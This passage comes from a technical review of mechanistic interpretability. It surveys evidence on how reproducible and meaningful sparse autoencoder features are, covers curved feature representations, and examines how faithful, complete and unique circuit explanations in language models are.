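averaged over many activations. The researcher chooses both the dictionary size F and the strength λ of the sparsity penalty.

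Suppose an activation extends a distance a along one direction in the dictionary. The loss (a − z)² + λz is lowest when the coefficient z is a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. The penalty therefore shrinks every coefficient and sets the weak ones to zero, so even a feature that fades smoothly to zero in the network acquires a threshold in the SAE. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients for each activation, setting the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses k instead of λ.

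These settings can determine which features appear. Leask and colleagues' paper and Smith (2024), *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, both give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose it uses six perpendicular directions of length 1. A dictionary of six directions can rebuild every coloured shape, and it rebuilds a blue square from "blue" and "square" with coefficients that add up to 2. A dictionary of nine can have one direction per combination. Its "blue square" direction rebuilds the same activation with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41, which lowers the penalty by 29%. Training would favour the nine combinations even though the network has only six features.

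### Different seeds, different features

SAE training starts from random weights, and its loss has many local minima. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the starting point matters. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same MLP of a small Pythia model, using the same data in the same order. They paired the features one to one to maximize overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder directions.

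Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even after nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the others.

The threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, which is lenient in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular. The similarities also fell into a high group and a low group, so the result does not depend much on the exact threshold. The unmatched features were not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active, but its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10.

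Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared in the other 95 runs. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The other 38% fell in between, so features do not divide cleanly into stable and unstable. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8%.

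The type of SAE mattered more. In an SAE with the standard penalty, 81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable. But this SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. Researchers can therefore gain uniqueness by accepting a worse reconstruction, but good performance does not guarantee uniqueness. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also distinguishes an SAE's functional behaviour from the reproducibility of its features.

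The unstable features contributed less to the reconstruction and to next-token predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because the unstable ones are active less often, and still found less damage to both. Many of the unstable features responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Yet the unstable features of different runs spanned much the same part of activation space.

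To see how this could happen, the researchers built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, while the features they used for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A plane has no preferred axes, so different runs can recover the same plane using different sets of directions that describe it equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

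### Features that split and combine

A small SAE may have one feature for text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. In an example Leask and colleagues take from earlier work, a larger SAE had three base64 features, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. If feature splitting only ever divided general features into more specific ones, a large enough dictionary might still reach atoms, meaning features that don't split any further.

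Leask and colleagues found that features also combine. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted individual features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error fell, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rose, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the combined SAE counted it twice. Some features of the larger SAE resembled several features of the smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

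To break such combinations into their components, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from about four of its own 2,304 directions. For example, it decomposed a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and space, along with electricity and words that start with E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's components picked that feature out of five candidates 73% of the time.

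The components explained 55% of the variance in the original directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the overlap is far greater than chance would produce. But nearly half of the variance remains unexplained, and the meta-SAE has its own dictionary size and sparsity setting. Leask and colleagues have good evidence that large SAEs contain composite features, but they do not claim to have found indivisible features.

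Absorption causes a subtler problem. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from Chanin and colleagues in which an SAE has one feature for words that start with L and another for "lion". Because "lion" always starts with L, the SAE can add the L direction to the "lion" feature and leave the L feature off for that word, which lowers the penalty as "blue square" did. Someone inspecting the L feature would see it respond to many L words but not to "lion", and might wrongly attribute this gap to the language model rather than the SAE.

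### What the dictionary leaves out

Leask and colleagues measured how much their GPT-2 dictionaries missed. Four of the eight show the trend:

| Dictionary size | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

"Loss recovered" compares the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations with its loss when the activations are set to zero. The score is 100% if the reconstruction leaves the normal loss unchanged and 0% if it raises the loss as much as zeroing does. Zeroing a whole layer raises the loss greatly, so 98% is less impressive than it sounds. If the normal loss were 3 and zeroing raised it to 10, a score of 98% would mean a loss of 3.14, and the model would typically give the correct token about 13% less probability.

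Larger dictionaries bring diminishing returns. The first doubling, from 768 to 1,536 directions, lowered the error by 18%, and the last lowered it by 6%. A dictionary with one direction for every activation in the data would have no error, but as Smith points out, that limit is uninteresting because such a dictionary would be a list of examples.

A low error also does not show that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three types explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%, so the task was solvable.

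When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% of the features and the other three types found between 7% and 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The features they recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones. This is the more worrying result for anyone hoping to find a rare but dangerous feature, although the features in this test were independent of one another and those in real models are not.

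### Whether the model uses the features

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damages a model's predictions. But any dictionary that reconstructs activations well contains directions whose removal damages predictions, so a test of whether stable features play a causal role needs a control.

Untrained transformers provide one control. Gerasimov and colleagues describe work by Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and obtained features with plausible automatic explanations. Even a random network's activations depend on the words in its input, so a feature can pick out a word or a type of word. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on a GPT-2 with random weights. The explanations again scored well, but the share of stable features collapsed. Unlike readable descriptions, reproducibility therefore distinguishes trained networks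 from untrained ones.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions whose dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values or could move only a limited distance from them. In the causal test, they replaced some of the SAE coefficients for a sentence about Paris with those for Tokyo. A perfect edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

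Fully trained SAEs scored between 0.72 and 0.74 at most sparsity levels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The versions with limited movement performed just as well, reaching 0.78 in one case. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such tests cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

However, directions can learn a lot even when their movement is limited. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so one that began unrelated to some real feature could still end with a cosine of 0.6 to it (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). With completely fixed random directions, the score dropped to between 0.57 and 0.62, so training the directions did help with causal editing. Random directions still scored surprisingly high, perhaps partly because the test also trains a mask to choose which of the 73,728 coefficients to swap.

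In another test, the researchers chose the single SAE feature that best separated texts with a given property, such as positive sentiment, and trained a simple classifier on it. Fixed random directions did no worse than trained ones. At one sparsity level, both gave an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a broad concept by chance.

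Researchers can also skip the dictionary and train a linear probe directly on the activations. If SAE features were the model's own units, detectors built from them should work at least as well as a probe, particularly on new kinds of text. Korznikov and colleagues list several studies from 2025 in which they did not. In some, including a study of probing by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAEs generalised poorly across tasks, and in others they underperformed in applications. Probes do have an advantage, because they are trained on the specific task being tested. A feature that performs worse than a probe may still be real, but the result removes one practical reason for thinking that the feature is the right unit.

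Even features with real effects may be too small to serve as units of behaviour. Ivanov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Prakash and colleagues in which researchers had to remove 2,538 SAE features to make a version of Gemma 2 2B refuse requests. Backup features became active when others were suppressed.

### Features that form a curve

All of these tests rely on the assumption that a feature is a direction. Some of the best-understood representations are curves, which are the hardest to describe with a dictionary of directions.

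In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) found circular features for the days of the week and the months of the year, and showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them for calendar arithmetic. A circle suits this task because adding days becomes a rotation. If the seven days are evenly spaced, adding two days to Saturday is a turn of 103°, which ends at Monday without a special rule for the end of the week. A straight line could need such a rule, because Sunday and Monday could be at opposite ends.

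Gurnee and colleagues (2025) described a curved surface that a language model uses to count the characters in a line of text. A model that writes lines of fixed width needs this count to decide when to start a new one. A straight line would store the count poorly, because 80 counts on a line of length 1 would be only about 0.0125 apart. A curve that winds through several dimensions can be much longer without extending farther from the origin, so neighbouring counts can be farther apart.

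Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, report similar curves and surfaces for years, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. They call these shapes manifolds, but admit the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". When they gradually moved activations from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the space between the two averages has a causal role.

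A simple calculation shows what an SAE does to a circle. Take a circle of radius 1 and a dictionary of evenly spaced directions in its plane. Four directions, pointing right, up, left and down, can rebuild every point exactly. So can any larger number, using the two directions nearest to each point:

| Directions | Range over which each is active | Average sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180° | 1.27 |
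| 8 | 90° | 1.05 |
| 16 | 45° | 1.01 |
| 32 | 22.5° | 1.003 |

Every row describes the same circle without error. But the sparsity penalty is proportional to the last column, so training favours more directions with narrower ranges when the dictionary has room for them. If the SAE can keep only one coefficient, the pieces become on-off, as in the semicircle example for the 3D shapes. Someone who looked only at a dictionary of 32 directions would then report 32 discrete states, even though the quantity is continuous.

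Bhalla and colleagues found this kind of tiling in real SAEs. On the weekday circle, different features were active for different days. On the curve for years, some features were active for years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade. All five types of SAE they tested spread each curve over more features than its dimensions required, and many of these features were partly redundant. In artificial data with known shapes, the number of features an SAE could use at once determined whether it broke a shape into unrelated pieces, represented it with a small fixed group, or spread it over many overlapping features.

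Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling also explains why different seeds give different features, since there are many ways to cut a curve into pieces. For a simple circle, the effect would be too small to explain the differences. If two SAEs each used eight evenly spaced directions, no direction would be more than 22.5° from its nearest counterpart, which gives a cosine of at least 0.92. Paulo and Belrose would have counted features that close as shared. Surfaces with more dimensions leave more room for mismatches, so the explanation may still hold for them.

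Ordinary text names only seven days, so a circular plot of the weekday representation does not establish that the representation is continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the ring, using 6,720 prompts that express different degrees of uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves."

Pairs of days that are far apart make the better test. If the model represents uncertainty by averaging two days, the activation halfway between Monday and Tuesday would lie at 90% of the circle's radius, which is hard to distinguish from the circle itself. Halfway between Monday and Thursday, it would lie at 22% of the radius, close to the centre. If the activation moved along the circle instead, it would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday, which are not in the prompt. So a circle of seven points can support calendar arithmetic even if the arc between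 the points represents nothing.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, uses the term "strong feature hypothesis" for the view that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model. The view depends on several premises, and one can accept some without the others.

The first claim is that networks represent features as directions. Smith considers it well established that they represent many features this way. Under the strong hypothesis, they represent all or nearly all features this way. Finding more examples does little to support the strong hypothesis, because a method that searches for directions will return directions. Curved representations are one kind of exception to this hypothesis.

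A network could also have knowledge that it does not explicitly represent. Smith borrows the argument for this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program may contain a representation of the board, but something still has to use it to choose a move. If that step consulted another representation, something would have to use that one too, so at some point the system must act without consulting a further representation. A network could therefore always move its knights correctly without having a feature for the rule that governs them.

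The second premise is superposition, which Smith finds comparatively unproblematic. The third is that each direction has a meaning a person can understand in isolation. Smith doubts that the world divides into simple concepts. It is unclear, for example, whether "greyhound" is a separate concept or a variation on "dog". Some directions might also represent steps in an internal procedure, like the variable that counts repetitions in a computer program, which has a precise role but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. A feature's meaning may also depend on the computation that uses it. In small Pythia models, Smith found features that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one type of sentence, although the texts that most strongly activated them suggested something more specific.

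If all three premises held, a complete catalogue of features would fully describe the network. Smith objects to cataloguing partly on practical grounds, because a larger dictionary may replace six simple features with nine combinations of them and so hide the structure it was meant to reveal.

Nested dictionaries answer the practical objection. The SAE orders its features and is trained to reconstruct the activation from the first few alone, then from a longer list, then from the whole dictionary. If the shortest list has six places, training favours filling them with the three colours and three shapes, because six of the nine colour-shape combinations could not reconstruct the other three.

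The evidence for nesting is mixed. In a test by Korznikov and colleagues, a nested dictionary was among the types that recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features, though those features had no general-to-specific structure that nesting could use. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related method, which trains one dictionary for several levels of sparsity at once. It reduced the unstable share from 9.8% to 2.8%, while the explained variance fell from 89.2% to 87.6%. Nesting may improve the catalogue, but it doesn't address tacit knowledge or features that make sense only as part of a procedure.

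Another reply keeps the catalogue but changes its entries from directions to small subspaces. The weekday circle would then be a single two-dimensional entry, and it would no longer matter where an SAE happened to cut it. The reproducible subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found support this idea. So far, though, researchers mostly have to reconstruct such entries by grouping the features of an ordinary SAE. Bhalla and colleagues do this by measuring which features tend to be active together or to exclude one another. Their method recovered known groups, such as temperature and colour, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard it as an unreliable workaround until someone designs a tool that looks for geometric objects directly. A dictionary of subspaces would also require researchers to choose how many dimensions each entry has.

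The most modest reply is that features need only be useful. Smith says SAEs can be worth pursuing even if the strong hypothesis is false. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as one practical way to divide activation space. This seems the most defensible position on current evidence, provided the SAE beats simple alternatives such as probes at the task.

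It does mean giving up one of the original hopes for the method. Paulo and Belrose recall the idea that researchers might list all of a model's features and verify that "a model will never lie". A useful feature for lying could help catch the kind of lies it responds to. Researchers could rule out every other kind only if the list were complete and the model lied only through features on it.

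## Circuits as units of description

Circuits are meant to explain how a model gets from its input to its output by showing which components act on which others. Even a complete list of features would not explain this.

A circuit C is a subgraph of the graph M, which contains all the model's components and connections. C is faithful if its performance, F(C), is close to the full model's performance, F(M). Researchers now use other criteria too, including two that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) added in its analysis of the best-known circuit in a language model.

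### Tracing a circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers, on prompts where one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". The model scored the correct name 3.56 higher than the other name on average, and scored it higher on 99.3% of prompts.

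Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component. Wang and colleagues used path patching, which changes the output only along a chosen route. They took the replacement activations from the same sentence with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes any clue about which name to choose. They then worked backwards from the answer.

The researchers began by patching each head's direct route to the final scores. Patching any of three late heads sharply lowered the score difference. On average, 59% of these heads' attention went to the correct name. To check that the heads copy what they attend to, the researchers passed names through the heads' weights. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

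To find what directs the name movers' attention, the researchers next patched the routes into the part of each name mover that determines where it attends. This pointed to four earlier heads, which attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John". When the researchers patched these heads, the name movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary".

These four heads depend on heads that detect the repetition at the second "John". Those detectors mainly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name. Supplying a false position lowered the score difference at least 88% as much as patching the four heads did, while changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of the effect. The model therefore seems to find the names, rule out the repeated one and output the other.

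The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including two that lower the correct answer's score and eight backups that take over if the name movers fail. Each head is counted only at the word positions where it performs its function, so the circuit contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs. On its own, it reached a score difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. However, Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs in place, and the model cannot do the task if every MLP after the first is removed. The circuit mostly describes how information moves between words and leaves out some of what the model computes.

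### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, A and B, and either one is enough to produce the answer. A circuit description that includes only A is perfectly faithful, although the model uses both.

Wang and colleagues defined a circuit C as complete if it and the full model M perform similarly whenever the same nodes are removed from both. Formally, the gap |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of the circuit's nodes, where F measures performance on the task and "∖K" means with K removed. If A and B can each produce the correct answer but the proposed circuit contains only A, then removing all of A leaves nothing of the circuit, while the model still answers correctly through B. The large gap shows that the circuit is incomplete.

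Minimality requires that for every node v in the circuit C, there is some set of nodes K such that removing v in addition to K changes performance a lot, meaning that |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. The circuit made of A and B together meets this requirement, because any node in A becomes essential once B is removed.

A set of 26 heads has 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. Random sets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps, but a search for the worst case found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's normal score difference. In the minimality test, every head made some difference, though for some it was only about 1% of the normal score difference.

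A smaller circuit without the backups and the two opposing heads differed from the full model's performance by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. The smaller circuit was therefore more faithful, but random removals showed more easily that it was incomplete.

The circuit did support a prediction. If the model works by ruling out repeated names, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should make it favor the wrong name, "John," more often. The model preferred "John" on 23% of prompts with such a sentence, and on 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

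### Filling in the removed parts

Removing a component means replacing its output with something else, and the choice of replacement affects the score. Suppose a head outputs 10 whenever a name should come next, plus 1 if the name is Mary or minus 1 if it is John. On a prompt where the name is Mary, it outputs 11.

| Replacement | New output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −11 |
| Average over both kinds of prompt | 10 | −1 |
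| Activation from a prompt about John | 9 | −2 |

Replacing an activation with zero removes the information that a name should come next. Replacing it with its average keeps that information and removes only the identity of the name, while replacing it with the activation from another prompt supplies a wrong name. Wang and colleagues used averages because they found that zeros gave noisy results.

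*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* re-examined Wang and colleagues' circuit under other reasonable choices of method. Replacing activations with those from other prompts, instead of averages, lowered the faithfulness score. So did replacing them at every word, instead of only at the words where a head is inactive in the circuit. Cutting individual edges instead of whole heads raised it. Wang and colleagues had proposed specific edges at specific words, so an edge-level test at those words fits their hypothesis best. In that test, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

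The percentage a circuit recovers also depends on how it is averaged across prompts. If the full model has score differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit has 3 and 2, the circuit recovers 100% of the average difference, but the average of the two percentages, 75% and 200%, is 137.5%. The scores for individual prompts also varied widely, so a good average can hide prompts where the circuit behaves quite differently from the model.

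The same paper used a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, to show how the choice of replacement activations affects the search for circuits. One of the model's edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. This edge counts as part of the circuit when its activations are replaced with zeros, which erase the position information, but not when they are replaced with activations from another input, which leave it unchanged. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss the correct circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the reference circuit was defined using the same kind of replacement as the search.

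Researchers can reasonably replace the parts outside a circuit with either zeros or averages, but the choice affects what the circuit includes. For the names task, a circuit tested with zeros would include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, while one tested with averages would cover only the choice between two names. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report which replacement they used.

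### How many circuits fit the evidence

Even a fixed method might not single out one circuit. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine a unique value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable in this sense. They used networks small enough to try every possibility.

Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. A simpler network shows how one set of activations can support two explanations. One neuron computes a + b, another computes ReLU(a + b − 1), and the output is the first minus twice the second.

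| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two readings of the network fit every row. If any positive value of the first neuron counts as "true", that neuron computes OR, the other neuron computes AND, and the output computes "OR but not AND". If only the value 1 counts as "true", the first neuron already computes XOR and the output passes that result on.

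An intervention distinguishes the two readings. If we give the first neuron the value it has on input (1, 1) while the network's input is (1, 0), the output becomes 2, which is closer to 1 than to 0. This agrees with "OR but not AND", which predicts 1, whereas the other reading predicts 0.

Méloux and colleagues tested both kinds of evidence in an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the correct answers perfectly on their own. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations as logic gates, an average of about 536 per circuit. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network that passed every intervention test, including matches for both algorithms.

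As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, possibly because it left fewer spare neurons. The researchers also examined the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits.

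These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement. If six connections make no difference to the output, including or omitting each one turns one circuit into 64. A strict minimality test would remove such duplicates. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate, and the two algorithms they matched to one network are clearly different explanations. It is unknown whether the same holds in large language models, because nobody can list all their circuits.

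### Two ways to add on a clock face

Researchers have also disagreed about real trained networks. The best-studied case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) studied a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, and found that it places each number on circles and adds by combining rotations. On a 12-hour clock, 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. These angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

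Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some similar networks average the two points instead of adding their angles. On the clock, 5 and 9, 6 and 8, and 11 and 3 all add up to 2. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 7 o'clock and the midpoint of the third lies in the opposite direction, towards 1 o'clock, so all three are on one line through the centre. The network can therefore identify the sum from the line, as if it had cut a pizza into slices.

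Averaging fails for opposite numbers such as 4 and 10, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. A "pizza" network therefore needs several circles with the numbers spaced differently on each. Its scores also depend on how far apart the inputs are, while those of a "clock" network depend only on the sum. Zhong and colleagues found that changing the strength of attention could switch a network between the two methods, and that some networks combined several methods.

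Two papers reached conflicting conclusions about how trained networks perform group multiplication. In a typical task, the network is given two ways of shuffling five objects and must find the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that networks turn each shuffle into a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded that the networks sort shuffles into families, such as all those that send the first object to the third place.

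Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, judged both explanations incomplete. They tested their own explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on shuffles of five objects. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

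Five objects can be shuffled in 120 ways, so these networks, which take a pair of shuffles as input, have only 14,400 possible inputs. Researchers could check them all but still reached different conclusions about the algorithm. Proving a bound tests an explanation more strictly than removing components does, because any part of the computation that the explanation misses weakens the guarantee.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza networks share one algorithm at a more abstract level. They may well be right, but someone who wants to predict which sums a network will be least confident about still needs to know which of the two methods it uses.

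### When the mapping does the work

Researchers can also study a network by proposing an algorithm first and then looking for its variables in the activations. This approach, called causal abstraction, uses an alignment map to translate activations into new coordinates and back. Researchers assign some of the new coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. They replace those coordinates with their values from another input, translate back, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

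Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. Their proof assumes that the inputs can be listed, that no two inputs produce identical activations in any layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. It also assumes that the network has room to hold the algorithm's steps in the correct order.

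If every input produces distinct activations, a map from activations to new coordinates can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input, computes the algorithm's variable and writes the result into a new coordinate. After researchers change that coordinate, the map looks up activations that lead to the predicted output. Every prediction comes true, even though the map computes the variable rather than the network.

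Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for the names task on Pythia language models of several sizes. Using a flexible map, they reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They measured this on prompts they had not used to fit the map, so testing on new examples did not reveal the problem. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, the algorithm's variables seemed easier to find in early layers than in the last one when the maps were rotations, but this difference vanished with flexible maps.

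Restricting the map to rotations avoids this trivial result, because a rotation can pick out directions but cannot compute the order of two names if the network has not already computed it. In the largest Pythia model tested, rotations came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task.

A drawback of the restriction is that it assumes networks store variables along directions or in flat subspaces. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers have questioned this assumption in both neuroscience and deep learning, and that small recurrent networks can learn nonlinear representations. It adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model.

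Linear maps can also give misleading results. In an experiment in *Parasite Features* (2026), a rotation combined with a more general linear map made a subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The map had connected two unrelated properties so that the combination behaved like the variable the researchers were looking for. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in the network each variable is. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network is a useful control, since any success there must come from the map.

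### Circuits that change with the prompts

Researchers usually find circuits from a sample of prompts. A circuit that describes the model should not depend on the choice of sample, but the circuits they find often do. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Méloux and co-workers in which the circuits from a standard search method changed markedly when the prompts were paraphrased.

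Anani and colleagues propose to keep only the stable parts. They run a search many times, each time deleting every example with probability p. If a component appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs, they include it, and if it is absent from more than that fraction, they exclude it. Otherwise they make no decision. They prove, with high statistical confidence, that these inclusions and exclusions would stay the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

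r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5. With p = 0.5, r is 0, so there is no guarantee at all. Protection against five edits therefore requires running the search on only about a tenth of the examples each time.

The resulting circuits were up to 80% smaller and up to 56% more accurate than the uncertified ones, with the largest gains in accuracy on images unlike those in the original sample. This suggests that many unstable components were by-products of the sample. But the guarantee covers only a few edits to the dataset, so it does not extend to paraphrasing every prompt in a large one. It also doesn't show that a circuit describes the model correctly, since a search method that ignored the data and always returned the same three heads would pass.

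Some instability may reflect real differences between prompts. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems in one dataset with an unrelated task, entity binding, in which a model reads which object is in which box and names the contents of one box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than removing everything. The circuit from the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Its high scores on both tasks thus came from two mechanisms combined in one circuit.

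They then wrote variants of the same task that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether each variant's circuit worked on the others. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but 0.27 on naming the eighth.

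The seven pairs with no transfer are the best evidence that one task label covers several mechanisms, because when a circuit transfers in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other. Counting shared edges would have revealed little, since the typical overlap was 0.45 for pairs with no transfer and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. For two circuits of 100 edges each, that is about 62 shared edges compared with 70.

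### Different edges, same computation

Circuits can also look different but work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy repeated sequences, and varied only how common the tokens were. Three searches per model in each of five conditions gave 75 circuits. Circuits for rare tokens had systematically more edges, which might suggest that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

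The transfer tests did not support this. Edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal activations between conditions did not disrupt the copying either. To check the tests, the researchers trained small transformers to use two rules that relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference.

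The search method is a likely explanation. If two edges carry the same information and the method removes edges one at a time, it can remove whichever it tests first but must then keep the other. A slight change in the data can reverse that choice, which changes the circuit even though the model is the same.

When scoring a circuit, many studies keep all the outgoing edges of every component in it, including edges that the circuit search rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Much of a circuit's score may therefore come from connections that are not part of it.

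The results of Bayat Makou and colleagues do not contradict those of Rai and colleagues, who changed the structure of the prompts as well as the tokens. Together, the two studies favour transfer tests over comparisons of edges.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which an algorithm stayed much the same across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed, which suggests describing circuits at a coarser grain. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise compares circuits through a more abstract description of each layer. But if the description is coarse enough, any two models that solve a task will match, since both "find the right name". A coarser description is useful only if it still rules something out, as "find the repeated name and suppress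 it" did when it predicted that repeating "Mary" would cause errors.

### Attribution graphs in a large model

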